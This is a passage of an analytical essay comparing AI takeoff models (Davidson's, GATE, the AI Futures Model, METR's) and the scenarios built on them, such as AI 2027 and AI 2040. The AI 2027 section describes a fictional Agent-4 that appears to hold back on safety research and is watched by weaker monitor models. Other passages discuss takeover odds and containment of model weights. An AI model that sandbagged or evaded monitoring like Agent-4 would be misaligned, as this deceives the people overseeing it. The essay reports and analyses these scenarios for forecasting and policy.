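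The one-year median for takeoff can't simply be moved to a later start date. Lifland told AXRP that the start date and speed of takeoff are closely correlated, because both depend on how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power and research. An SC in March 2027 would have been a sign that progress takes relatively little computing power and research, and the remaining steps would then probably be short as well. If the SC arrives in 2029 because progress is harder than expected, the later steps should probably take more human years too, although the company would have more chips by then.

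## Simulation models of the whole process

In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose in advance how many years each step would take humans alone and the multiplier by which AI would speed it up. A simulation instead calculates these values as it runs, working through the feedback loop one short period at a time.

The main simulations all convert computing power directly into an amount of labour instead of counting copies as Dean did. A million slow copies therefore usually count the same as a hundred thousand copies running ten times as fast. The models differ much more in how that labour leads to better software.

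### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, depends heavily on two guesses. One is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work, for which Davidson's median was about 10³⁶ FLOP. The other is how much less compute is needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their share of economic output in 2020. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of these tasks and AI that can do all of them, so it excludes later progress to superintelligence.

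According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model is built on three production functions, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and AI can replace people only on tasks it can already do. In each period, the economy's output pays for more chips, while research makes chips and software more efficient. Companies can then train larger models, which do more of the tasks in all three areas. Investment also jumps once people notice how valuable AI could be. The user sets the paths of population and general productivity.

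Davidson's ranges gave a median date of 2045 for full automation of cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. The AI Futures Project gives the original date as 2040 with Davidson's own settings. It says chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data the model's median dates fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The main weakness of Davidson's model is its compute requirement. Davidson took it from earlier work that compared AI training with the human brain, and nobody can check that comparison until AI gets close to full automation. The model's major advantage is that it includes the whole economy, so more and better chips can continue the takeoff when better software isn't enough.

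### GATE

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. In March 2025 it released a model of its own, which it described in the paper *GATE* (2025). GATE keeps Davidson's two guesses and puts them into a simple formula. If *E* is effective training compute, with an allowance for letting models think longer, the share of tasks that AI can do is

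10% + 90% × log(*E*/*E*₀) / log(*E*₁/*E*₀).

*E*₀ is the level of effective compute at which automation starts to rise above its initial 10%, and *E*₁ is the level at which AI can do everything. By default *E*₁ is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP and *E*₀ comes to about 4×10³⁰, so effective compute has to grow roughly 900,000-fold between them. At the 13-fold yearly growth that Kwa assumed for early 2026, this would take a little over five years without any acceleration. Epoch AI considered values of *E*₁ from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ plausible. At the same pace, effective compute would take about seven years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

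GATE then calculates the number of "digital workers" for each task by dividing the inference compute assigned to the task by what one worker needs. By default, a worker needs between 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. An H100 does about 3×10²² FLOP a year, so a worker on the hardest task would need around 30 of them at first, although better software later reduces that. In the earlier counts based on finished work, several workers shared one chip. A model can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training by thinking for longer. If a task needs ten times the training compute of the largest model, each worker on it uses 100 times as much inference compute. GATE does not include thinking speed.

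These workers don't do research directly. In GATE, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is proportional to

*I*^λ / *S*^φ,

where *I* is the money spent on software research. A further factor slows growth as software approaches a ceiling. With the default λ of 0.14, spending ten times as much makes software improve only 38% faster. AI can therefore speed up its own development only by making the economy richer, which pays for more research and chips. In Potlogea and Ho (2025), *AI and explosive growth redux*, two of the people behind GATE acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine one. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% that year.

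The model also replaces companies with a single benevolent planner, who divides the world's output between consumption and investment and knows in advance that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the announced budget of OpenAI's Stargate project, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. When they made the planner unsure how far automation could go and unable to capture all the benefits of research, first-year investment fell only from 24% to 15% of world output. They take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But even with these changes, investment in the model is so far above actual investment that the model probably omits something important about how investors decide.

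According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with its median settings predicts full automation in 2034. In *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, Epoch AI advised against reading its output as precise predictions. The model is more useful for studying how automation, investment and growth affect each other. It is a poor guide to what happens after full automation, because the model's planner then has no reason to train a better AI model.

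### Automating coding in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues based the AI Futures Model on a measured trend instead of a comparison with the brain. They extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length they thought an automated coder (AC) would need. An AC can replace a project's whole coding staff while using 5% of the project's computing power. Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was about 125 years of human work.

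The model uses the horizon only to determine how much effective compute an AC requires. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute. The modellers fixed this curve at two points. It reaches 100% at the AC, and at the start it matches their estimate that AI was already as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers.

For each task, the model adds the work of human coders to the work of AI, which is the computing power assigned to the task multiplied by how efficiently AI does it. Extra work on one task only slightly compensates for a shortage on another, so the tasks that only humans can do limit total coding labour. If AI had unlimited capacity on 90% of the tasks, the total would rise about 32-fold, including the gain from moving all the human coders to the remaining 10%.

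The problems with the horizon trend also affect this part of the model. Kokotajlo's settings assume that each doubling of the horizon gets easier. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, the AC arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also used the faster pace of recent years, about four months per doubling, it arrived in 2030. He also worried that METR would soon be unable to measure the trend, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and to test on people.

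### From coding to research progress

Coding labour next goes through two reductions. The model takes its square root, because many coders working in parallel achieve less than a few very fast ones. Having 900 times as many coders therefore counts the same as making the original coders 30 times as fast. The model then combines this adjusted labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the project completes experiments:

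throughput = [*a* × (compute^0.65)^(−0.155) + (1 − *a*) × (labour^0.5)^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155).

This is the usual formula for combining labour and experiment compute, with σ at about 0.87. The weight *a* determines the limit on how fast experiments could go with unlimited coding labour. The modellers' 90% range for that limit is 2 to 201 times the normal speed. In the next table, the limit is fixed at 20, the geometric midpoint of the range, and only the amount of coding labour changes.

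| Coding labour | Speed of experiments |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.1 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

Each hundredfold increase in coders speeds up progress by a smaller factor than the one before. Ten times as much experiment compute speeds it up 2.5-fold, more than the first hundredfold increase in coders does. So a company that has automated its coding gains little from running more copies of its AI coder and can gain much more by choosing better experiments.

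Research taste represents that choice. It multiplies throughput directly, so twice the taste means twice the research effort however few chips the company has:

research effort = taste × throughput,

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^β.

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the new *S* by training compute gives the new effective compute, which raises AI's taste and the share of coding that AI can do, and the cycle repeats.

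The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so each experiment the better researcher chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it matches the best human's taste using 1% of the project's computing power and can also do all the coding. The computing budgets for taste and coding total 6%, the same share that Dean assigned to AI researchers. On the model's scale, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would have a taste of about 50.

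Kwa, who summarised the model before building his own, doubted that this scale still works so far beyond human ability. The modellers replied that taste levels off in the full model as it approaches a limit, and that a survey of 12 people supported the scale within the human range. The climb from 3.7 to 50 is an extrapolation beyond that range.

Kwa also questioned how the model measures a company's overall taste. The model averages over the researchers, replacing each human once AI is better, but the few top people who set the direction probably matter far more than an average suggests. The modellers agreed and had meant to change this before release, but ran out of time. The change could matter a lot early in takeoff, when AI is better than most of the staff but not yet better than the people in charge.

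Two other simplifications affect the AI workforce. The project divides its chips in fixed proportions, although a real company would move them as its needs changed. Running copies faster has no separate effect, because the model depends only on how much work AI does. Kokotajlo listed speed among the parts of the takeoff model that he wanted to reconsider.

### An explosion driven by taste alone

Once AI does all the research, better taste leads to better software, which leads to AI with better taste. The modellers ask whether this cycle could keep accelerating without new chips or further gains in coding, a case they call a taste-only singularity.

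Suppose that each doubling of effective compute doubles AI's taste *m* times. With everything else fixed, research speeds up in proportion to *S*^*m* and slows down in proportion to *S*^β, so progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β. Each doubling of research speed then takes

2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, which makes each doubling take about 20% longer than the last. In the median case, then, taste alone does not produce an explosion. But the margin is small, and if *m* were 27% higher, progress would no longer slow down.

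Going from the SAR's taste to the SIAR's takes just under four doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take about 32 months in Lifland's median case and 15 months in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulated runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model.

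The simulations usually go faster than this calculation because the company keeps getting new chips. At the median value of *m*, reaching the SIAR takes about 15 doublings of effective compute, or a 38,000-fold increase. Larger training runs can provide some of those doublings, so a takeoff in the AI Futures Model can continue when better taste alone would not sustain it.

The most important number is *m*, and the evidence for it is indirect. The modellers looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on various other measures, then assumed a similar speed for taste. Repeating a test such as TasteVal on each new generation of models would give a far better estimate.

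### How fast and how soon

Lifland ran the model with his own inputs and then adjusted the results for what it leaves out:

| Time from AC to ASI | In the model | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

The larger adjustment is for automated chip design and production, which would need time to have much effect. He also expected that a company with almost unlimited AI labour would shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thought unknown mistakes in the model probably made takeoff look too fast, but he gave more weight to its omission of chip automation and this shift in research. The middle run of the simulation took five years from AC to ASI, while Lifland's median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. The model therefore only partly supports a forecast of very fast takeoff.

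Fast takeoffs are more common in runs where coding is automated early. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the *AI 2027* model did, twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link is right, because if coding is automated later, the extra chips available by then could make takeoff extremely fast.

Lifland adjusted the model's median date for full coding automation in the other direction, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

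To explain why the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, the AI Futures Project compared the two on the old milestone, the superhuman coder, with every input at its median. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 if horizon doublings get easier and September 2028 if they don't, while the new model gave December 2031. The modellers broke down the five-year difference:

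| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes partly from fixing mistakes that critics had already found in the old model. Only about 0.6 years of it comes from slower measured progress on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longer forecast therefore mostly reflects a better calculation and is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

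### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his model for METR in about 15 hours, to see whether so much detail was necessary. It has two equations:

growth rate of *S* = [*L* / (1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ / *S*^β

*f* = 1 / [1 + (*H* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*].

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do. *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of that research. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and extra computing power speed up research, and *v* measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

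The first equation has no term for AI labour. Kwa assumed that once AI can do a task, it does it so much faster than people that the task never holds research up. Running more copies of the AI, or running them faster, therefore makes no difference. Only human labour is scarce, and as AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on those that remain. If AI can do 90% of the work, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task.

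This is a reasonable simplification while people still do a substantial part of the work. It also keeps the effect of automation small, because Kwa's values for α lie between about 0.1 and 0.35. Even at 99% automation, research goes only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would with the same staff and chips but no AI. Growth in computing power contributes more to progress than growth in labour.

Kwa drew most of his inputs from ranges. He assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and that moving from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumed that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029, after which both staff and computing power grow more slowly.

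The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most runs, software is at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035, and research output has grown 300-fold to 3,000-fold. The date of 99% automation depends most on β and *v*. Increasing β to 0.9 delays it to 2034, and it falls after 2036 only if returns diminish fast and automation is slow. Labour's share of research has surprisingly little effect, because labour and computing power both grow quickly.

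Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI never automates everything, progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another, and horizon growth gets no extra acceleration. But Kwa also set σ between labour and computing power at exactly 1, which makes progress faster than in the AI Futures Model because it puts no limit on what extra chips can achieve.

The model's main weakness is that it stops before the most disputed part of takeoff. It also can't be tested on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Its result still matters to the larger debate because the model projects nearly complete automation in the early 2030s without any of the assumptions that make takeoff explosive.

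### The exchange over the simpler model

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. The AI Futures modellers replied that his model gave an implausibly high probability of reaching 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output suggested.

They also disagreed about σ. Lifland had rejected a value of 1 because it implies that infinite computing power would produce infinitely fast progress with the same staff. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, and said the choice hardly matters when the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold. The modellers answered that this is true in his model but not in theirs, where AI can take over coding completely and labour then grows far more. Both points are correct, so the simpler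 model can't be used to determine how fast takeoff would be.

They disagreed mainly about evidence. Kwa wanted to replace time horizons with direct measurements of how much AI increases researchers' output, which he thought would narrow the forecasts considerably. For example, if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, then by his formula it was doing 37.5% of the work. If it was doing at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising steeply enough that AI would do 95% of AI research by the time its horizon reached 14 years. That is far below Lifland's median of 125 years, so Kwa thought the latest dates in the AI Futures Model were already unlikely.

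The modellers doubted that such measurements would be much more precise, and a correction they made during the discussion supports their doubt. The 1.6 was an outdated figure from their website, and the correct figure was 1.8. With 1.8, Kwa's calculation reaches 95% at a horizon of about one year instead of 14. The correction strengthens his case against very late dates, but it also shows how much a small error in a productivity estimate can change the forecast. Kwa and one of the modellers agreed that direct measurements could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026.

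### What each model holds fixed

The headline results cover different periods. Davidson's 3.6 years end at full automation of cognitive work, while Lifland's probabilities cover the period starting when AI can do all of a project's coding. METR's model doesn't cover AI that surpasses human researchers.

The remaining differences in takeoff speed are best explained by whether a model lets AI's research taste keep improving beyond the human level, and how quickly. GATE and METR's model don't include this improvement, so their progress depends heavily on money or chips. The Full Takeoff Model automates research tasks but doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Only the AI Futures Model allows AI to make each experiment many times more valuable than the best human could, and its value of *m* largely determines whether takeoff lasts months or many years.

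| Model | What it holds fixed or takes as given | How AI labour improves software | Result for takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Population, general productivity and the compute needed for full automation | AI does research tasks, and a richer economy buys more chips | Median of 3.6 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| GATE | Growth of the human workforce, general productivity and the compute needed for full automation | Only through higher output, which pays for more research | Very fast economic growth, but no software intelligence explosion |
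| AI Futures Model | Growth of chips and human staff, and how the project divides its chips | More coding labour at first, then better taste | 26% chance of ASI within a year of the AC and 43% within three years |
| METR's simpler model | Growth of chips and human staff, and a lasting need for human work | AI frees people for the tasks it cannot do | 99% automation around 2032, with no estimate beyond that |

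## What scenario writers do with the numbers

Scenario writers add rival governments, spies and frightened employees, which the simulation models don't include. In their stories, the number and speed of the AI researchers determine how long people have to notice a problem and act on it.

### Checking the work of a faster workforce

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI workforce does roughly a year of work every week by September 2027, because its copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. The human staff fall behind months earlier. In April they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. By June the best researchers wake up each morning to another week of progress. When they suggest an idea, Agent-3 often sends back a report showing it tested the idea three weeks earlier. Research would still slow by half without them, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with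 the results.

The volume of text alone rules out human checking. In March, 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed produce 60 million words a second. Keeping up would take more than nine million people reading around the clock at 380 words a minute. OpenBrain therefore uses Agent-2 to monitor Agent-3, and later Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, so each monitor is less capable than the model it watches. Agent-3 eventually finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its internal workings, as if it had been holding back. The safety team becomes suspicious because of this and some ambiguous readings from inside the model, but it has no proof.

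The number of copies and their speed cause different problems for supervision. If OpenBrain ran 15 million copies at human speed instead of 300,000 at 50 times that speed, its staff would have just as much to read. But managers could meet, argue and change course before each copy had done another year of thinking. A company that cared about supervising its AI might therefore prefer more, slower copies than Dean assumed.

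### What a two-month lead is worth

OpenBrain's main rival is DeepCent, a fictional company that leads China's merged AI effort. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind. OpenBrain's progress multiplier at that point is about 1.5, so the gap equals nine months of algorithmic progress by researchers working without AI.

China then steals Agent-2 and by August 2027 has cut OpenBrain's lead to two months. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 in June to 25, while DeepCent's has reached 10. At those rates, OpenBrain makes almost three years of ordinary progress in two months, so DeepCent is much further behind in research even though it is closer in calendar time.

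A high multiplier also means that a pause loses more progress. When the safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, OpenBrain's multiplier is about 50, so a one-month pause gives up about four years of progress at the ordinary pace. A two-month pause could erase the company's whole lead. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's leaders don't think they have time to investigate. The story splits into its two endings at this decision. With a lead of a year, they could wait, so the dilemma depends as much on the theft as on the speed of the AI.

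The shares of computing power affect who wants a deal. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. DeepCent advances at about half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to the shortage of chips. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rules of thumb for takeoff, halving experiment compute cuts the pace to 76% and halving the number of AI researchers cuts it to 80%, so halving both gives a similar result, about 60%.

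In AI 2027, China expects to fall further behind and is interested in an arms control treaty. American officials mostly prefer to increase their lead. They draw up a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power to 50%, five times China's. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips. The calculations make these motives believable, but they don't show how a real government would weigh them.

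### How the story was written

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then the draft was scrapped and the process repeated. It draws on feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. *AI 2027* says it was written with no particular ending in mind. The first ending completed was the race, in which OpenBrain keeps going. A more hopeful branch from the same decision was written next, based on what would most likely leave humans in control. That branch went through several versions, and *AI 2027* doesn't recommend it as a plan.

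Kokotajlo has given a fuller account of the models' role than Lifland gave AXRP. Both say the compute projections went straight into the story. For an early practice scenario, the team used a simplified version of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Later takeoff work supplied the milestones and their multipliers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't remember how much it had changed the pace of events. The year 2027 was originally Kokotajlo's median. When later modelling and other evidence moved his median to 2028, the team kept the story's dates because changing them would have barely affected the implications. The timelines model served mostly as a check, since the team would have rewritten the story if the model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

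The published figures fit this account. In the story, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027 with a multiplier of 25, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for that milestone. But superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the median in their takeoff forecast, even though both start from a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Only part of the story is therefore a model's output. An error in Dean's chip forecast would also make the number of copies wrong. A bug in the timelines model, like the one titotal exposed, weakens the case for 2027 as the date but doesn't affect the mechanism of the story. The leaked memo and the two-month lead come from the writers' judgement. The supplements did shape the figures for the chips and the multipliers, although some readers have concluded that they played no real part.

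### AI 2040: slower progress with far more copies

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It depicts a course the group recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When work on the scenario began, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the odds of superintelligence by 2030 at roughly even. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the scenario and its supplements.

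In 2029, the scenario has the two countries declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models. Training resumes in 2030 under joint limits, and companies have to publish nearly all of their AI research. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*, 2026). AI improves until 2035, when it matches the top human experts in every field. The governments then stop it from becoming more capable while researchers work on making it trustworthy.

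Plan A does little to restrict the world's supply of chips. By Hamamoto's account, the stock reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, about 600 times what Dean projected for the end of 2027. That requires growth of 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year, faster than Dean's 2.25-fold. Governments mainly control what companies do with the chips. They steer progress towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm.

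Plan A weakens the feedback loop by letting the AI workforce grow while limiting how far it can speed up AI research. Its takeoff is therefore slower than in the Agent-4 scenario, even though its workforce is far larger. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo imagined a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed. They would do as much thinking as 100 billion people, over 6,000 times as much as the Agent-4 workforce of September 2027. If they used all 60 billion H100e, each chip would support 1.7 people's worth of thinking, close to the lower estimates for existing models.

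Lifland estimated how long takeoff would last under five policies, each starting in early 2029. His figures cover the time from an automated coder to an AI capable of taking over the world:

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, a verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% |
| Sabotaging China's projects and spending the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% |
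| Buying time with domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% |
| The leading company spending some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% |
| Racing at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than the alternatives in the table. The percentages reflect his judgement that more time would help, so they are not evidence for it.

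The extra time would allow far more safety research. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes AIs doing tens of billions of researcher-years of this work. Agent-4's whole workforce could do only about 2.5 million years of thinking during OpenBrain's two-month lead, and OpenBrain couldn't trust the results. Under Plan A, people would first test whether the AIs do honest work, and would keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

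In the discussion under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one reader objected that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years whatever the rules. An *AI 2040* contributor replied that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. The team put the chance that such a project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The larger danger is that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then, which the team put at about 50%.

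If the deal did collapse, companies could race with all the chips they had accumulated. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, so takeoff would be faster than if nobody had slowed it. To guard against this, each country in the scenario builds its new data centres where its rival could destroy or seize them, China in Canada and America in Mongolia. It would be extraordinary for either government to accept this. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave fewer chips for a race, but better algorithms would eventually make each chip more dangerous.

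Kokotajlo also supports smaller steps, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research and development. In Dean's budget for late 2027, customers get only 13%. If every other use shrank proportionally to fit within 20%, the number of AI researchers would fall from 600,000 to about 138,000, and experiments would get 8% of the chips instead of 35%. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rules of thumb, research would run at about a third of its previous pace. That would be a large delay, but software progress could still accelerate.

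The team doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Hamamoto, five of its authors put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15% and the chance of the race at 25% to 50%.

### Selective optimism

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* and asked him to publish his remaining objections at the launch. In "Selective Optimism", Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and argued that readers can't tell which events its writers want, which they merely expect and which they included to make the plan easier to accept. His main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040, only two years after the chapter where AI safety becomes a science. He wanted a far slower handover and advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

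Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz added that the writers would also prefer a slower handover, and that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. But Astral Codex Ten supports Ngo's complaint. Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains there that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. A reader of the main story could easily mistake that timing for advice.

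Ngo also thought the scenario made a race between America and China seem too natural. He expected both governments to become cautious because AI would threaten the balance of power at home, and he wanted any treaty to build on domestic regulation. Mowshowitz answered that a plan that ignored the two countries' distrust of each other would seem unrealistic in Washington. Later that month, Kokotajlo took a position close to Ngo's, telling Rodriguez and Cox that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

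Ngo's last objection is that anyone predicting a sudden takeoff should explain why AI's effects on the world would catch up with its test scores, which had risen much faster. His leading explanation for the gap was that many clever workers can fail to make cumulative progress. Psychology has many able researchers, but he thought their work over recent decades had added little to a robust understanding of the mind.

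Ngo's objection is a good challenge to any model that converts copies into labour and labour into progress. Kokotajlo replied that AI speeding up research inside AI companies is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one, and that it was arriving faster than almost everyone had expected. Also, in much of AI research, unlike in psychology, a researcher can run an experiment and get a score. OpenAI's ten thousand agents did combine their work into a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. The objection applies better to choosing research directions, where mistakes may take months to show.

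### Several futures instead of one

Other scenario writers don't commit to a single path. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer or many control it.

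The think tank began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether China is less than a year behind. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into broad types. It left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because they were less useful for planning, though it considered them plausible. The number of scenarios of each type therefore doesn't indicate how likely that type is.

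This method covers more possibilities but loses most of the information about pace. One of the nine questions is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Multipliers of 4, 25 and 50 all count as "yes", although in *AI 2027* the difference between them determines whether there is time for a two-month pause.

The plateau scenario tests a step that most takeoff models take for granted, from more computing power to much more capable AI. In 2027 its leading company trains a model with five times as much compute as was used for any public model. In one ending the new model is only slightly better, and AI stocks crash. In the other it works reliably on long tasks, and within a year hackers are using an equivalent model that a rival has made freely available. The computing power is the same in both endings, so a government with a correct forecast of chips would still not have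 known which one to prepare for.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also has five stories, built from six uncertainties. It leaves out the British government's response so that officials can try their own policies in each story. That makes it easier to compare policies, but officials have to work out for themselves how companies and other countries would react to them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that imminent superintelligence and business as usual are not the only possibilities. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast AI has effects. They accept that AI may automate AI research, but they don't accept that superintelligence must follow. They also see AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers pulling far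 ahead of its performance on open-ended ones.

The AI Futures Project had already answered a related argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that its present limits won't matter. In *AI 2027*, slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay takeoff, because OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. The disagreement therefore depends on whether that research is open-ended enough to need human judgement. If it is, the workforce of AI copies stalls inside the company too. Otherwise, slow-moving organisations would mostly delay the benefits of AI, and would also respond slowly to its dangers.

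### Whether detail helps or misleads

If a story has 20 events, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only a 12% chance. Yet detail can make a story seem more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a study in which one group of professional forecasters judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with America, and another group judged the probability of a break in relations alone. The first group gave the higher probability. This matters for *AI 2027* because many of its readers will remember the plot better than the probabilities. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president.

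The case for concrete scenarios is strongest in policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. For example, the rule "pause if the AI seems deceptive" would be hard to apply in *AI 2027*, where the evidence of deception is ambiguous, the suspected AI runs the company's cybersecurity, and a rival is two months behind. A government doesn't have to believe the whole story to see that it should decide beforehand how much evidence would justify a pause.

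The best reply to the objection that a detailed scenario is improbable is to ask how likely the features that matter for a decision are. The exact plot of *AI 2027*, including the stolen model and the leaked memo, was always very unlikely. But Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under three years, which is high enough to plan for and doesn't depend on those plot events.

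A single story can still hide how much its lessons depend on the speed it assumes. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become almost four years, and OpenBrain could investigate Agent-4 for months without giving up much progress. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that governments combine scenarios with specific, quantified projections. They could, for example, replay the main decisions in *AI 2027* at several speeds and with different leads over competitors to see which policies work only if takeoff is slow.

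## How the projections compare with events so far

In December 2026, the date *AI 2027* gives for its superhuman coder was still three months away. Chip growth had stayed close to Dean's forecast, and one commercial service already ran a model faster than Agent-4's copies think in the scenario. Research speed is harder to check. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the scenario's figure for the end of that year as 1.9 times.

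### Faster coding

METR ran randomised trials to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, although the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

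METR called the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part for $50 an hour, and those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken.

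Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. Anthropic's employees estimated their coding speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Such surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

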